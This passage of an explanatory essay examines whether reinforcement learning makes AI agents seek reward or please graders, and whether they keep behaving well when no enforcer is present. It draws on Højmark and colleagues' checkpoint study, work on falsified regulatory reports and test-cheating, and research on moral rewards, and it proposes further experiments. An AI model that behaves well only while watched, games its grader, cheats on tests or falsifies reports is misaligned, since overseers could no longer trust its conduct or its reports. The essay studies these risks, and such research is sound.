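| Checkpoint | Documents say grader rewards completing the task | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

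A test in which models could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint that believed honesty was rewarded kept its promise 91% of the time, so it would have looked reliable to researchers who saw only that checkpoint. An agent that spares apples to please an enforcer would look just as reliable while the enforcer was present.

The increase was smaller and less certain in some of the coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including the possibility that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none could adequately account for the results.

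The study is only indirect evidence about absent enforcers, because the documents changed the models' beliefs about what the grader wanted, not about whether a grader existed. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to generalize poorly when nobody is grading them. But such a model might also keep behaving as if it were being graded, much as the berry-eating agents still avoided the taboo berry when they were alone.

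Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues found large differences between models. On one question of coding style, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average lean toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, but similar training raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15.

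The same method could test restraint in a shared fishery. An experimenter would train a language model on its earnings in a game where other fishers can fine it, then make two copies. One copy would be trained further on documents saying that the fishers can still impose fines, and the other on documents saying that they no longer can. If both copies took the same modest catch when they could earn more by taking more, the model's restraint would not depend on its belief in enforcement. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter would have to check that both copies use the information in the documents when choosing a catch. Changing the belief through training should work better than announcing the new rule in the prompt, which a capable model might recognize as a test.

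### Variety favors strategies that work everywhere

Varied training helped in CoinRun because running right no longer always led to the coin. But a grader determines the reward, so pleasing it always earns reward during training. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that does what its developers intend, so adding more kinds of tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

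Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over a set of environments. Training can reinforce a habit specific to one environment 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only ten times if there are 1,000. In either case, it can reinforce a strategy that works in every environment 10,000 times.

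*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be for that reasoning to take over. This threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. If that holds for real models, making reward-seeking rare before reinforcement learning begins would help prevent it from taking over, but it could still do so if training were varied enough.

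Designers might train an agent to harvest apples, fish, berries and water from shared supplies, with enforcers punishing overharvesting of each. Every task would reinforce the strategy of finding out what others punish and avoiding it, whereas only the apple task would reinforce a habit of sparing the last apple. That strategy could help the agent fit into unfamiliar groups, but it gives the agent no reason to spare anything once nobody punishes overharvesting.

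Every game would reinforce a general preference for healthy stocks as well as a tendency to please the enforcers, so variety alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Having some episodes that visibly lack enforcers favors the tendency to please them, because the general preference loses reward in each of those episodes, whichever resource is at stake.

### Moral rewards that carried over

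Designers can avoid this by making the reward itself depend on good conduct. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language-model agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma using intrinsic rewards. A designer calculates these rewards from the agent's moral conduct instead of leaving punishment to other players. Some of the rewards depended on whether the agent's actions followed a moral rule, and others on the consequences for both players. Certain moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games, in which a table gives the payoffs for each combination of choices. Agents could also unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training.

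*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to show that the agents had learned a general moral framework. It also objects that the training focused on the agents' choices and ignored their reasoning. An agent could have learned little more than to pick the option that looks cooperative, which would work well in most games of this kind.

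Training can transfer more broadly, at least in some models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. After 100 training steps, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in areas its training had not covered, and resisted prompts meant to give it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

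The coverage of a reward is a more likely explanation for why these traits carried over than its source. A moral reward usually applies to every relevant act in training, so p and f are both 1, and the agent gets no sign that the penalty is sometimes absent. Fellow agents, by contrast, miss violations and wander off, and the agent can see them leave. The social preferences that designers gave some agents in the apple game had the same advantage as moral rewards, since they applied whether or not anyone was nearby. The source of the reward probably doesn't explain the result, because a simple learning algorithm receives only a number. It makes the same adjustment whether a neighbor fined the agent 3 points or the designer's reward function deducted them.

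An experiment with four groups of agents could separate the effect of who penalizes overharvesting from the effect of whether every violation is penalized. The reward function would deduct 3 points for overharvesting in two groups, and fellow agents would impose the same penalty in the other two. Within each pair, one group would be penalized for every violation and the other only when a red neighbor was in view. All four groups would then harvest with no red neighbor present and no penalties. If penalizing every violation is what matters, the two groups penalized only near a red neighbor should overharvest, while the other two should hold back at least for a while. If the source of the penalty matters, the two groups trained by fellow agents should overharvest more than the two trained by the reward function.

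The source of a reward or penalty could still matter for language models, because they can reason about who is judging them. A prompt that describes other players' fines gives a model an explicit sign of enforcement to look for, whereas the model may never read about a moral reward that exists only in training. But a model that seeks reward could treat whoever scores it as another enforcer, even when the reward is for moral conduct.

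The agents that carried cooperation into new matrix games may therefore have come to value it, or they may have expected graders of such games to reward it. Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. One copy of a trained agent would read that graders reward cooperation and users want the highest individual score, and the other would read the reverse. If both copies remembered what they had read but still cooperated equally often, a desire to please graders would probably not explain the transfer.
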